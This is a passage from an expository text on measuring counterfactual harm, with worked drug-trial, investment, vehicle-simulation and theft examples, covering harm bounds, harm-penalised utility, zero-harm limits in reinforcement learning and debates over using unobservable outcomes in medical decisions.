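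Suppose the hospital has a blood test for robustness to the disease. It is equally accurate for robust and non-robust patients, and its errors are unrelated to resistance or allergy. If the test is 90% accurate, 90% of the patients who test positive would live untreated, but only 80% of them live on treatment 2. At least 10% of them must therefore be people whom the drug kills and who would otherwise have lived. Those who test positive are half of all patients, so the expected harm is at least 0.05. Repeating the calculation for other levels of accuracy gives these ranges:

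| Accuracy of the robustness test | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 80% | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 90% | 0 to 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 95% | 0 to 0.035 | 0.075 to 0.125 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.1 |

The hospital learns nothing new about treatment 2 from a test that is 80% accurate, but at 95% accuracy the ranges no longer overlap, so the trial shows that treatment 2 does more harm.

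The last row illustrates a theorem by Kallus. The data identify the share of people harmed only if, in almost every group where the two policies differ, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the treatments. A perfect robustness test meets this condition because, without treatment, all the robust patients live and all the others die. Real tests rarely predict outcomes so well, so exact identification is rare.

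Recording more characteristics also divides patients into smaller groups. In small groups, untreated patients will sometimes do better than treated ones by chance, and a simple calculation will count the difference as proof of harm. Kallus develops an estimation method that reduces the effect of errors in the estimated survival rates. Even when most of these estimates are wrong, the resulting bounds on harm remain valid, though wider than necessary.

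The limits assume that no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome. A randomised trial ensures this, but hospital records don't. The limits also assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which would be false for a vaccine that slows the spread of a disease.

### Replaying a simulation

In a simulator, the analyst can read the noise values directly and reuse them, as Vaskov and colleagues do.

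Restarting the simulator with the same random seed doesn't always give two runs the same conditions. Suppose a program draws random numbers in order, and steering uses one more number than braking. Once one run steers where the other brakes, every later event gets a different number in each run. To prevent this, the programmer has to attach each number to a specific event, such as the friction of a given stretch of road.

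The answer is exact for the simulator but may not be for the world. Vaskov and colleagues note that a random environment can always be written as fixed equations plus noise, but those equations may not be unique. Two simulators could match every recorded crash rate and still give different answers about which crashes braking would have prevented.

### Outcomes measured on a scale

Many outcomes are amounts, such as a symptom score, rather than life or death. For these, Richens and colleagues derive a closed formula from a model with one shared noise variable:

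Y(a) = μ(a) + s(a) × e

Here *μ(a)* is the average outcome under action *a*, *s(a)* is its standard deviation, and *e* is a standard normal variable that takes the same value for a given patient under every action. A patient at the 90th percentile without treatment would therefore also be at the 90th percentile with it.

Let *m* be the treatment's average advantage over the default and *d* the absolute difference between the two standard deviations. If utility equals the outcome, the expected harm is

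E[h] = d × φ(m/d) − m × Φ(−m/d)

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and *Φ* is the area to its left. The individual effect is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation *d*, and the formula averages the losses in its negative tail. If both standard deviations are the same, *d* is zero and every patient gains exactly *m*, so a treatment that helps on average harms nobody.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the assumption of a single shared noise variable by using a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. The analyst estimates the mean and variance of the outcome under each action, then chooses a correlation *ρ* between the two outcomes of the same patient. With a Gaussian copula, and outcomes that are themselves normally distributed, the share of patients who do worse under the treatment is

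Φ(−m/σ), where σ = √(s² + s̄² − 2ρ s s̄)

and *s* and *s̄* are the standard deviations under the treatment and the default.

Suppose the treatment has an average advantage of 1 and both standard deviations are 2. With a correlation of 0.9, σ is √(4 + 4 − 7.2) = 0.894, and the share is Φ(−1.118) = 0.13. The table adds the expected harm, which we get by putting *σ* in place of *d* in the earlier formula:

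| Correlation | Share who do worse | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| −0.9 | 0.40 | 1.11 |

Changing the assumed correlation from 0.9 to −0.9 triples the share of patients who do worse, but it multiplies the expected harm by almost 19. The size of the losses is much more sensitive to this assumption than their frequency is.

The formula from Richens and colleagues is the special case where the correlation is 1. It gives the lowest expected harm compatible with the two outcome distributions, so a modeller who uses it has chosen the assumption most favourable to the treatment. Their model of aripiprazole uses a similar assumption. Each patient's share of the ordinary variation between patients is the same at every dose, so it cancels out.

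No data on single outcomes can determine the correlation, so *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends varying it over a plausible range to see how much the result changes. For expected harm, varying it from 1 to −1 covers every value that two normal distributions allow, which in this example is 0 to 1.15. It doesn't cover every possible share of patients who do worse. The Gaussian copula allows shares up to 0.40, but the general limits that Kallus derives run from 0 to 0.80. A share of 0.80 would require about 80% of patients to lose a little while the other 20% gain a lot. No correlation in the Gaussian model produces that pattern, so an analyst who varies only the correlation would miss it.

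### Moving between states

A sequential decision problem often has a limited number of states, such as stages of a disease, with known probabilities of moving between them. These probabilities don't determine counterfactual outcomes either. Oberst and Sontag show this with four possible next states:

| Next state | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
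| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A simple way to generate the next state is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments with these lengths, pick a random point, and move to the state whose segment contains it. Suppose the patient moves to state 2. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, her point lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same point leads to state 3 under the alternative. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it leads to state 4 instead. Suppose also that the alternative is the default, and that state 4 is recovery and has value 1, while the other states have value 0. The harm is then 0 with the first order and 1 with the second, although both orders match the table exactly.

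The first order moves this patient from state 2 to state 3, even though the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that rules this out. A patient who reached state *i* can end up in a different state *j* under the alternative only if the alternative multiplies the probability of *j* by more than it multiplies the probability of *i*. The factor is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so our patient would have either stayed in state 2 or reached state 4.

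A Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible next state *j* a score,

log P(j | s, a) + g_j

and the patient moves to the state with the highest score. The *g_j* are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that makes the model reproduce the transition probabilities exactly. To find a counterfactual outcome, the analyst can draw many sets of *g* values, keep those that lead to the observed next state, and recalculate the scores with the default's probabilities. In the example, the patient would have stayed in state 2 with probability 0.77 and reached state 4 with probability 0.23, so the harm is 0.23.

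That number comes from the Gumbel distribution. Other models that satisfy the stability condition can put the probability of reaching state 4 anywhere from 0 to 1.

Over a course of treatment, the analyst repeats the calculation at each step. The same *g* values apply whatever state the patient is in, so a lucky month in her actual course counts as evidence that she would have been lucky in a state she never reached. In the infection example, by contrast, recovery and flare-ups had separate causes. A modeller should check whether one kind of luck can sensibly carry over to another.

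Gumbel-max models have a serious drawback for measuring harm. Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, the assumption that a treatment that helps on average makes nobody worse off. Fitting such a model to survival and death in the treatment example gives both treatments a harm of zero, which is wrong for treatment 2.

Recording the cause of death partly fixes this. Treatment 2 then has three possible outcomes: survival, death from the disease and death from an allergic reaction. The Gumbel-max model now gives it a harm of 0.056, while treatment 1 still has zero. The ranking is right, but 0.056 is only a little over half the true value of 0.1. The estimate is too low because, in the Gumbel-max model, an allergic death is evidence that the patient had a low score for survival, which also makes her less likely to survive untreated, whereas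 allergy and robustness are unrelated in the patient model.

Oberst and Sontag use their method mainly to choose cases for experts to review. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compare each patient's actual course with the one a learned policy would probably have produced, and select the patients with the largest differences. Doctors can then check whether the predicted improvement is plausible. This use is more modest than reporting a harm figure, because an expert examines each case before anyone relies on the prediction.

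An analyst who doesn't want to choose a mechanism can calculate limits instead, but limits for single steps widen quickly when combined. If the counterfactual probability of staying well is between 0.4 and 0.9 each month, the probability of staying well for three months is between 0.064 and 0.729. When comparing whole courses of care, it may be better to consider each policy a single treatment. If 80% of patients survive under one policy and 50% under the default, the expected harm is between 0 and 0.2, however many decisions each policy involves.

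### The harm an agent expects from its own decision

A related problem is finding out how much harm an AI system's decision would do according to the system's own model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that observers can't determine this from the system's behaviour alone. The proof assumes that the system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each available decision in the environment where the observers see it act.

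The treatment example shows why this isn't enough. In a grounded program's model, 80% of patients survive with treatment 2 and 50% survive untreated, but *q* could still have any value from 0 to 0.2. The prescriptions of a program that maximises expected utility don't depend on *q*, so they can't be used to infer its value.

Bellot and colleagues derive limits on such beliefs from quantities that observers can estimate. They also show that the same uncertainty can affect what a system does in a new environment. In their example, a medical program learns how two treatments affect patients whose blood pressure varies naturally, and is then used for patients whose blood pressure is controlled by another drug. Two internal models fit all the earlier data, but one predicts average outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8 for the two treatments, and the other predicts 0.8 and 0.4. The program would recommend a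 different treatment under each model, and observers couldn't tell which to expect by watching it with its original patients.

### Reporting a range

When the data give only a range, an analyst should report the range first, and then the figure that each further assumption would give. For the two drugs, this would look as follows:

| What the analyst assumes beyond the trial's survival rates | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
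|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Neither drug makes anyone worse off | 0 | 0 |
| Outcomes with and without the drug are independent | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A Gumbel-max model, with causes of death recorded | 0 | 0.056 |
| The three independent traits of the patient model | 0 | 0.1 |

There is no particular reason to use the midpoint of the range as the estimate. It happens to be correct for treatment 2, but it gives treatment 1 a harm of 0.1 when the true value is zero.

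The report should also separate this uncertainty from ordinary sampling error. A larger trial makes the estimates of both ends of the range more precise, but it doesn't narrow the range itself. If a trial estimates the upper end as 0.2 with a margin of error of 0.03, the harm could be as high as 0.23, and enrolling more patients can remove only the 0.03 margin.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on harm in place of the unknown harm when the aim is to keep harm within an acceptable ratio to benefit. This is cautious when comparing a treatment with the default, because the true harm can't be higher. It is less reliable when comparing two treatments, because the limit may overstate one treatment's harm much more than the other's. The default needs separate handling, because entering "no treatment" as both the treatment and the default gives an upper limit of 0.5, although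 the default's harm relative to itself is zero.

A range can also show which data to collect next. For these two drugs, it would help to give patients an accurate test for robustness before treatment.

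## Using measured harm to choose actions

A decision-maker who has estimated the harm of each action can multiply it by a weight, subtract the result from the action's utility, and choose the action with the highest score. Or she can set a limit on harm, possibly zero, and choose the best action within that limit.

### Subtracting harm from utility

Richens and colleagues define the harm-penalised utility of an action as

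V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. If λ is zero, the agent simply maximises expected utility. Expected utility already includes benefit minus harm, so the penalty counts the harm again. The agent in effect maximises

E[benefit] − (1 + λ) E[harm]

and accepts an extra unit of harm only if it brings more than 1 + λ extra units of benefit.

If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. If the default is treatment 2, treatment 1 scores 0.8 − 0.16λ and treatment 2 scores 0.8, so any positive λ favours treatment 2.

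The size of λ matters when the doctor has only treatment 2. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5 and treating them scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so she treats them if λ is below 3 and leaves them untreated if it is above 3.

For sequences of decisions, Richens and colleagues put the penalty into the Bellman equation, the standard formula for the long-run value of an action. Their harm-averse version is

Q(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × [ R(a, s, s′) − λ h(a, s, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(a′, s′) ]

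The outer sum runs over the next states *s′*. For each one, the agent takes the reward, subtracts λ times the harm of the step, and adds the value of continuing from there under its policy π. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. An agent can learn these values by trial and error, as it would ordinary values, but it needs a causal model to calculate *h*.

Because *h* covers a single step, the penalty can rule out a treatment that is beneficial over a longer period. In the linear simulation discussed earlier, one person was better off over two periods with treatment (0.652) than without it (0.592), despite a harm of 0.06 in the first period. Without discounting, the equation gives treatment a value of 0.652 − 0.06λ, so an agent with λ above 1 withholds it.

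### Alice's investment under two defaults

The investment example from Richens and colleagues shows how much a decision can depend on the default. As before, Alice's return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her assistant can multiply the investment by any number *K* from 0 to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and refund her $80.

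Suppose the default is to leave the investment alone. Multiplying by 20 harms Alice whenever the market return is negative, because it multiplies her loss. The closed formula from the previous section gives an expected harm of

19 × 100 × [φ(1) − Φ(−1)] = 1,900 × 0.0833 = $158.30

Adding $10 harms nobody, since Alice ends up $10 better off however the market moves.

Now suppose the default is to return the money. Adding $10 still leaves Alice's money in the market, with an average advantage of $30 over the default and a standard deviation of $100. The expected harm is

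100 × φ(0.3) − 30 × Φ(−0.3) = 38.14 − 11.46 = $26.68

The table gives each action's score, which is its expected return minus 15 times its expected harm.

| Action | Expected return | Harm if the default is to leave the investment alone | Score | Harm if the default is to return the money | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $158.3 | −374 | $179.7 | −696 |
| Leave it alone | $100 | $0 | 100 | $30.7 | −360 |
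| Add $10 | $110 | $0 | 110 | $26.7 | −290 |
| Cancel | $80 | $50.7 | −680 | $0 | 80 |

The assistant adds $10 under the first default and cancels under the second. No other value of *K* does better in either case. Richens and colleagues work out only the first default, where they say a harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's expected return. Under the second default, the assistant gives up $30 of expected return to avoid the chance of leaving her with less than $80.

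The paper compares this assistant with a risk-averse one, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return. The risk-averse assistant never adds the $10, whatever weight it gives to variance. It enlarges the investment at low weights and cancels it once the weight passes 0.003125. The variance is the same whether the assistant or the market causes a loss, so the risk-averse assistant protects Alice from the market by cancelling an investment she chose herself. A harm-averse assistant behaves similarly when the default is to return the money, because harm then means any return below $80.

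The choice is also sensitive to λ. With the first default, the assistant multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is below about 11.9 and adds $10 when λ is above that. Harm and expected return both increase linearly with *K*, so no value of λ leads the assistant to choose a moderate increase.

### Setting a limit on harm

A limit on expected harm can produce choices that no penalty on harm would. If Alice's assistant may cause at most $50 of expected harm relative to leaving the investment alone, it multiplies the investment by 7, for an expected return of $700.

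*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes both methods, but measures harm by the share of people harmed instead of the amount they lose. One method chooses the policy that maximises the outcome minus β times the harm rate. The other maximises the outcome while keeping the harm rate below δ. The policy that is best for a given β is also best for a suitable δ, but the investment example shows that a policy that is best for a given δ may not be best for any β.

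In the second round of the paper's four-patient example, surgery raises the average outcome per patient from 2.75 to 3 but harms half the patients. The penalty therefore favours medication in that round when β is above 0.5.

The strictest limit is zero, which Vaskov and colleagues use for their simulated vehicles. They start from a problem with ordinary safety constraints, which many learning programs enforce by subtracting a penalty for each violation and raising the penalty's weight until the violations stop. If a vehicle starts too close to a wall to stop in time, no policy can prevent the violation, so the weight keeps rising and learning becomes unstable. A limit of zero harm avoids this because the default policy always satisfies it. The program still uses a penalty weight, much like λ, but adjusts it during training.

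A limit of zero harm is too strict for most of medicine. It would rule out treatment 2 even when a doctor has no other treatment to offer. It would also rule out aripiprazole in the model from Richens and colleagues, where every dose above zero has some expected harm.

### Why rewarding outcomes isn't enough

If a hospital adjusts the reward to penalise deaths on treatment 2 more than deaths on treatment 1, a program that maximises the reward will choose treatment 1 without calculating what would have happened to anyone. But Richens and colleagues prove that no adjustment of this kind can reliably replace counterfactuals in every environment.

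An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent can maximise it by taking a strictly harmful action. Harm-penalised utility with a positive λ is never strictly harmful, because the less harmful alternative would score higher.

A factual objective is the average of some function J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action a, the circumstances x and the actual outcome y. Examples include expected utility and a reward model trained on human feedback. According to the theorem, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes the objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change.

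A factual objective can't reliably keep an agent from choosing the more harmful drug, as two environments show. In the first, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.1, as in the original example. In the second, these values are swapped. Both drugs save 80% of patients in both environments, which is possible because the survival rates allow each drug's harm to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. A factual objective depends only on those rates, so it ranks the drugs the same way in both environments. If it ranks one drug higher, the agent chooses the more harmful drug in one of the environments. If it ranks them equally, the agent may choose the more harmful drug in either.

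The full proof constructs such environments for any utility function that meets a condition called outcome dependence. The best outcome under each action must be better than the worst outcome under any other, for the default and at least two other actions. The proof has four steps:

1. Allow only the best and worst outcomes of each action, and set their probabilities so that all three actions have the same expected utility.
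2. Make a person's outcomes under different actions independent. Both non-default actions then have some expected harm.
3. If one does more harm than the other, replace it with a random mixture of that action and the default, with the proportions chosen to make the harms equal.
4. Change how often the worst outcome of the first action falls on people who would have had the best outcome under the default. This raises or lowers that action's harm without changing the probability of any actual outcome.

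The objective can't detect the last change, so it must rank the two options wrongly in one direction or the other.

The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. It further assumes that the objective stays the same when the environment changes, although designers who noticed the change could write a new objective. The theorem guarantees that a damaging change exists, but not that it is likely.

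The theorem as stated has an exception that Richens and colleagues don't mention. An objective that gives 1 for the default action and 0 for anything else is factual, and maximizing it always leads to the default action, which has zero harm and so can never be strictly harmful. The proof doesn't cover this case because it uses a choice between two options, neither of which is simply the default. The theorem therefore applies to agents that must choose between departures from the default.

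The theorem also doesn't show that a harm-averse agent would do better in practice. The two environments produce identical trial results, so an agent that learned only from trials couldn't tell which drug to avoid, whatever its objective. Harm-penalised utility gives the right answer only if the agent's causal model is right. Richens and colleagues accept that a harm-averse agent with a poor model can still do harm.

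### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues apply the penalty to doses of aripiprazole. They use a published model, fitted to several randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's score on a standard symptom scale improves at each dose. The default is a dose of zero, and utility is the improvement in score.

The predicted average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg, where the model's published parameters imply about 77% less harm and 0.9% less effect. The paper also reports that lowering the dose can reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect, but that result is for a dose of about 16.3 mg.

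| Dose per day | Average improvement | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 points | 0.0052 points |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 points | 0.0012 points |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 points | 0.0005 points |

The reductions are large in proportion but tiny in absolute terms. At the most effective dose, the expected harm is about one two-thousandth of the average improvement, which is why λ has to be so large to affect the choice. In the model, only about 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse on that dose than on none.

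Two modelling choices help keep the figure low. Ordinary variation between patients cancels out of the comparison, as described in the previous section. Utility is the improvement in symptoms, so side effects that don't change the symptom score don't count as harm. The results show that a small change in dose can greatly reduce harm as the model defines it, but they aren't a reason to change anyone's prescription.

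Richens and colleagues use the same model to give an example of a factual objective going wrong. A risk-averse agent normally picks a lower dose because outcomes vary less at lower doses. They then add a source of variation that is strongest in untreated patients and shrinks as the dose rises. They say the agent now chooses a dose that is both less effective and more harmful.

Whether this is true depends on how the sources of variation combine. If one noise variable drives them all, as in the paper's closed formula, lowering the dose from 19.3 to 17 mg raises the expected harm from 0.10 to 0.14. But the paper's equation has separate noise terms, and with those the same reduction lowers the expected harm from 0.87 to 0.59, so the risk-averse agent does less harm. The theorem doesn't rely on this example.

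### Rovers and parking trucks

Vaskov and colleagues tested the zero-harm limit on the simulated rover and tractor-trailer described earlier. The friction in the rover's corridor varies from run to run. The truck parks with its exact wheelbase unknown, and faster collisions count as more serious violations.

Neither braking default was very capable. The rover's default failed from 50% of its random starting positions, and the truck's failed from 22%. Vaskov and colleagues trained each learned policy with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the safety rule.

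The table shows some of the rules. "Stays safe" is the share of runs without a violation, counting only the runs that the default would have completed safely.

| Safety rule during training | Rover stays safe | Rover does harm | Truck stays safe | Truck does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violations, training from easy starts only | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Violations no worse than the default's on average | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
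| Violations no more probable than the default's on average | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| No worse than the default on average from each state reached | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Zero expected harm | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Zero probability of harm | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

A harm limit gave the best result in each simulation, but the rover did best with a limit on the probability of harm and the truck with a limit on its amount. Vaskov and colleagues explain that in some positions the truck could avoid harm only by braking at exactly full strength, which the learned policy rarely did because it draws its actions from a bell curve. A limit on probability treats nearly full braking as no better than a bad crash. The explanation is plausible, but a designer would have to choose between the two limits before seeing these results.

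The advantage was clearest for the truck, where the zero-expected-harm policy caused harm in 11% of runs and the next-best policy caused harm in 14%. For the rover, the gaps were only a few percentage points, and the published tables give no margins of error. The policies with the lowest harm also reached their goals most often, so the limit on harm didn't reduce performance in these simulations.

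The weak defaults seem to have done little damage. The truck trained for zero expected harm avoided violations that its default would have committed about as often as it avoided other violations. The harm limit gave it no reason to avoid those its default would have committed, but its parking task may have, because a truck can't park after it crashes.

Checking harm added 5% to the rover's training time and 25% to the truck's.

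More recent work handles unavoidable violations without a default. In *FAITH* (2026), harm depends only on the current state, such as how far a vehicle is outside a safe region. The policy is trained to stay safe where possible and otherwise to keep the worst violation small. In a test with a point moving along a line, it stayed safe in every run that started from a position where that was possible, even though the reward was highest outside the safe region. From positions where a violation was unavoidable, it tied for the lowest peak harm with a program that subtracted a heavy penalty from its reward. The method needs no counterfactual, but its harm score doesn't separate the damage a vehicle causes from the damage it inherits.

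### HIV treatment

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests its harm-rate penalty with a two-stage program. The program first estimates the harm rate of each recorded action and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome. It then uses a standard algorithm to learn a policy from the adjusted records. Because the adjustment happens before learning begins, other researchers could use it with a different algorithm.

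In two simulations, each with 1,000 people, 20 time steps and 100 repetitions, the program caused less harm than a version that ignored harm, a random policy, and the policy that had generated the data. In the linear simulation, its average outcome was slightly lower than that of the version that ignored harm. Raising β lowered both the harm and the outcome.

The HIV results, for synthetic patients, show a larger cost. These are the estimates when the assumed correlation between a patient's outcomes under different treatments is zero:

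| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalises harm, β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Penalises harm, β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Penalises harm, β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

With β = 5, the harm rate falls by 70% and the average outcome falls by 16%. The paper describes this outcome as comparable. Whether the trade-off is good depends on how much the harmed patients lose, which the harm rate doesn't measure. A patient who does slightly worse than on the reference treatment counts as much as one whose treatment fails completely. The paper's supplement gives a version that penalises the size of the loss instead.

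A sensitivity test repeated the analysis with correlations of 0.5 and 1. The policy that ignores harm has a harm rate of 0.268 in all three settings, and the rates for existing practice and random treatment don't change either. Under the paper's formula, a policy's harm rate should generally change with the correlation. This suggests that the correlation was varied when training the harm-averse policy but not when measuring harm, in which case the test gives little information about how uncertain the harm rates are.

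### Matching a baseline on average

Many safety methods are less demanding and require only that a new policy do at least as well as the default on average. In safe policy improvement, a hospital would adopt a new policy only if records from its existing one show, with high confidence, that the new policy's average outcome is no worse. A conservative bandit algorithm learns by trying actions whose rewards it doesn't know, but after every round its total expected reward must be at least a set fraction, such as 90%, of what the default would have earned.

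These rules need only averages, which a trial or good records can provide, so they avoid the main difficulty in estimating harm. But either rule would let a hospital switch from treatment 1 to treatment 2, even though 16 in 100 patients would die because of the switch.

An average over time also lets an agent offset later harm with earlier gains. Suppose the default saves half of all patients, and a program must save at least 90% as many as the default would. If the program uses treatment 1 on its first 100 patients, it saves 80 on average and needs only 45. It could then give the next 77 patients a drug that kills all of them and still meet the requirement, because 90% of the default's survivors among 177 patients is just under 80. A real algorithm also seeks a high reward, so it wouldn't choose a drug that it estimated to be this deadly, but the safety rule wouldn't prevent that choice.

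In simulations by Vaskov and colleagues, the truck under an average-only rule, which required its violations to be no worse than the default's on average, was the least safe of all the trucks tested. It avoided a violation in only 80% of the runs that the default would have completed safely. The rover under the same rule did about as well as most of the other rovers, so the weakness doesn't appear in every environment.

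### Should unobservable outcomes guide decisions?

Some statisticians object to any use of counterfactual harm in decisions, even when the estimate is correct. The dispute is mainly about personalised medicine. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that a doctor should consider how likely a treatment is to help or harm the individual patient, because an average effect can hide this. They also argue that combining trial data with records of what patients choose for themselves can reveal these probabilities when neither source can alone.

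The following example has the same structure as theirs. In a trial, 49 in 100 people survive on a drug and 21 in 100 survive without it, and the figures are the same for men and women. Outside the trial, people choose for themselves:

| Per 100 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the drug | 70, of whom 49 live | 70, of whom 19 live |
| Refuse the drug | 30, of whom 21 live | 30, of whom 21 live |

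In the trial, 21 men in 100 survive without the drug. All 21 are men who refuse it, so every man who chooses the drug would die without it. Similarly, all 49 men in 100 who can survive with the drug are men who choose it, so every man who refuses it would die if he took it. The drug would therefore save 49 men in 100 and kill 21.

Among women, the 21 in 100 who would live without the drug are again all refusers. With the drug, 49 would live. Only 19 of those choose it, so the other 30 must be all 30 women who refuse it. The drug would therefore save 28 women and kill none. The average effect is 28 percentage points for both sexes, but the harm is 0.21 for men and zero for women.

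Dawid and Senn, in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), reject this approach as dangerously misguided. They argue that a doctor needs only the probability of each outcome under each treatment, for patients like hers. A patient will either take the drug or not, so only one of the patient's two possible outcomes will ever happen.

Using measured harm to choose actions can lower survival, as the men in the example show. A doctor who gives all men the same treatment and has a λ above 4/3 withholds the drug, because 49 is less than (1 + λ) × 21. As a result, 21 in 100 men survive instead of 49. A doctor who looks only at survival rates can let the men choose, and 70 in 100 then live. The men's choices evidently reflect something about their condition, and she can use that information without calculating anyone's counterfactual outcome. She would recommend the drug to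 women, because 49 in 100 live on it and only 40 in 100 live when they choose for themselves.

Sarvet and Stensrud, in *Perspectives on Harm in Personalized Medicine*, contrast the counterfactual definition of harm with one that compares how groups of patients fare under different treatments. The choice of definition affects which treatment a doctor should recommend. Under the second definition, treatment 2 isn't harmful relative to no treatment, since it raises survival from 50% to 80%. Before anyone knows who is allergic, every patient has a better chance with treatment 2 and so has reason to accept it, but a doctor who weighs counterfactual harm with a λ above 3 would refuse to give it.

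Defenders of the counterfactual measure can reply that data can sometimes determine its probabilities, as the example shows. But the choices in the example are unusually informative, and with less extreme figures the same kinds of data would give only a range. The method also assumes that the people in the trial and the people in the records come from the same population.

Richens and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that people care about the cause of a loss as well as its size. If Alice minds losses caused by her assistant more than losses caused by the market, a rule based only on her returns leaves out something she values. Dawid and Senn could answer that she should then add a penalty for such losses to her utility function. But by the theorem on factual objectives, a penalty that depends only on the action and the actual outcome can't reflect in every environment whether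 the assistant caused the loss.

The two sides disagree most when avoiding harm means accepting a worse average outcome. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 2 does not worsen the average outcome. A doctor could use a very small λ to break such ties, and if her causal model were wrong, she would still have chosen a drug that saves 80 patients in 100.

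## Cases the default comparison gets wrong, and definitions that replace it

A doctor can use the right causal model and a sensible default and still calculate a harm figure that few people would accept. This usually happens when a second threat would have left the patient no better off even if the doctor had not acted.

### A theft that would have happened anyway

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. The natural default for Alice is not to steal, but Bob would have lost the clubs under that default too, so the comparison assigns her theft zero harm. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause produces the outcome before another can. As Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) report in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Ben Bradley considers the two most serious problems for theories of harm to be preemption and distinguishing harm from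 a failure to benefit.

Treatment 2 preempts the disease in the same way. Of every 100 patients, it kills 10 whom the disease would have killed anyway, so the default comparison does not count them as harmed.

Richens and colleagues handle the robbery with path-specific harm. Alice's decision affects Bob by two causal routes, one direct and one through Eve, who steals only if Alice doesn't. The ordinary comparison lets a change in Alice's action spread along both routes. Path-specific harm lets it spread only along the routes that the analyst includes:

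1. Infer the noise values from what happened, as before.
2. Replace the agent's action with the default.
3. Recalculate each variable. Where an included route leads into it, use the value that the cause would have had under the default. Where an excluded route leads into it, use the value that the cause actually had.
4. Compare the person's utility with what she actually got, and count zero if she would have been no better off.

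In symbols, if *g* is the set of included routes and *Y_g(ā)* is the outcome that step 3 produces, then

h_g(a, x, y) = Σ P( Y_g(ā) = y\* | a, x, y ) × max{ 0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y) }

Suppose the clubs are worth 1 to Bob. If we remove Alice's theft but hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob him, Bob still has his clubs, so the harm is 1. Richens and colleagues call this the direct harm, and the ordinary figure of zero the total harm.

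The same method works for the drugs if the model has a separate variable for death from the disease. A patient whom treatment 2 kills does not die of the disease. If we hold that fixed, she would have lived without the drug, so the expected harm of treatment 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The harm of treatment 1 stays at zero because the patients who die on it die of the disease.

### The small theft and the merciful shot

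To measure path-specific harm, someone must choose which paths count, and two cases show how much the measured harm depends on that choice. Richens and colleagues adapt them from the "preventing worse" problem of the philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg.

Two thieves, Alice and Eve, are following Bob, who has $2. Alice robs him first and takes $1. Eve would have taken both dollars, but she can't rob him once someone else has. In the other case, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly.

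Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't. Yet the same equations describe both cases. Richens and colleagues score Bob's outcomes from 0 to 2:

| | Actual outcome | Outcome if Alice does nothing | Outcome if Alice does nothing and Eve still doesn't act | Total harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | keeps $1 (1) | keeps nothing (0) | keeps $2 (2) | 0 | 1 |
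| Shot | dies painlessly (1) | dies by torture (0) | lives (2) | 0 | 1 |

No formula that uses only these equations and scores can distinguish the cases. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct harm for the theft and the total harm for the shot. They argue that it would be wrong to exclude the shot's effect on what Eve would do, because that effect is why Alice fired. They add that the direct harm of the shot instead measures whether shooting someone is harmful in itself.

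They also cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see harm when an agent caused it directly than when it was a side effect. This supports having two measures, but it doesn't explain the thief and shooter cases, since both agents act on Bob directly.

### Choosing the path to suit the verdict

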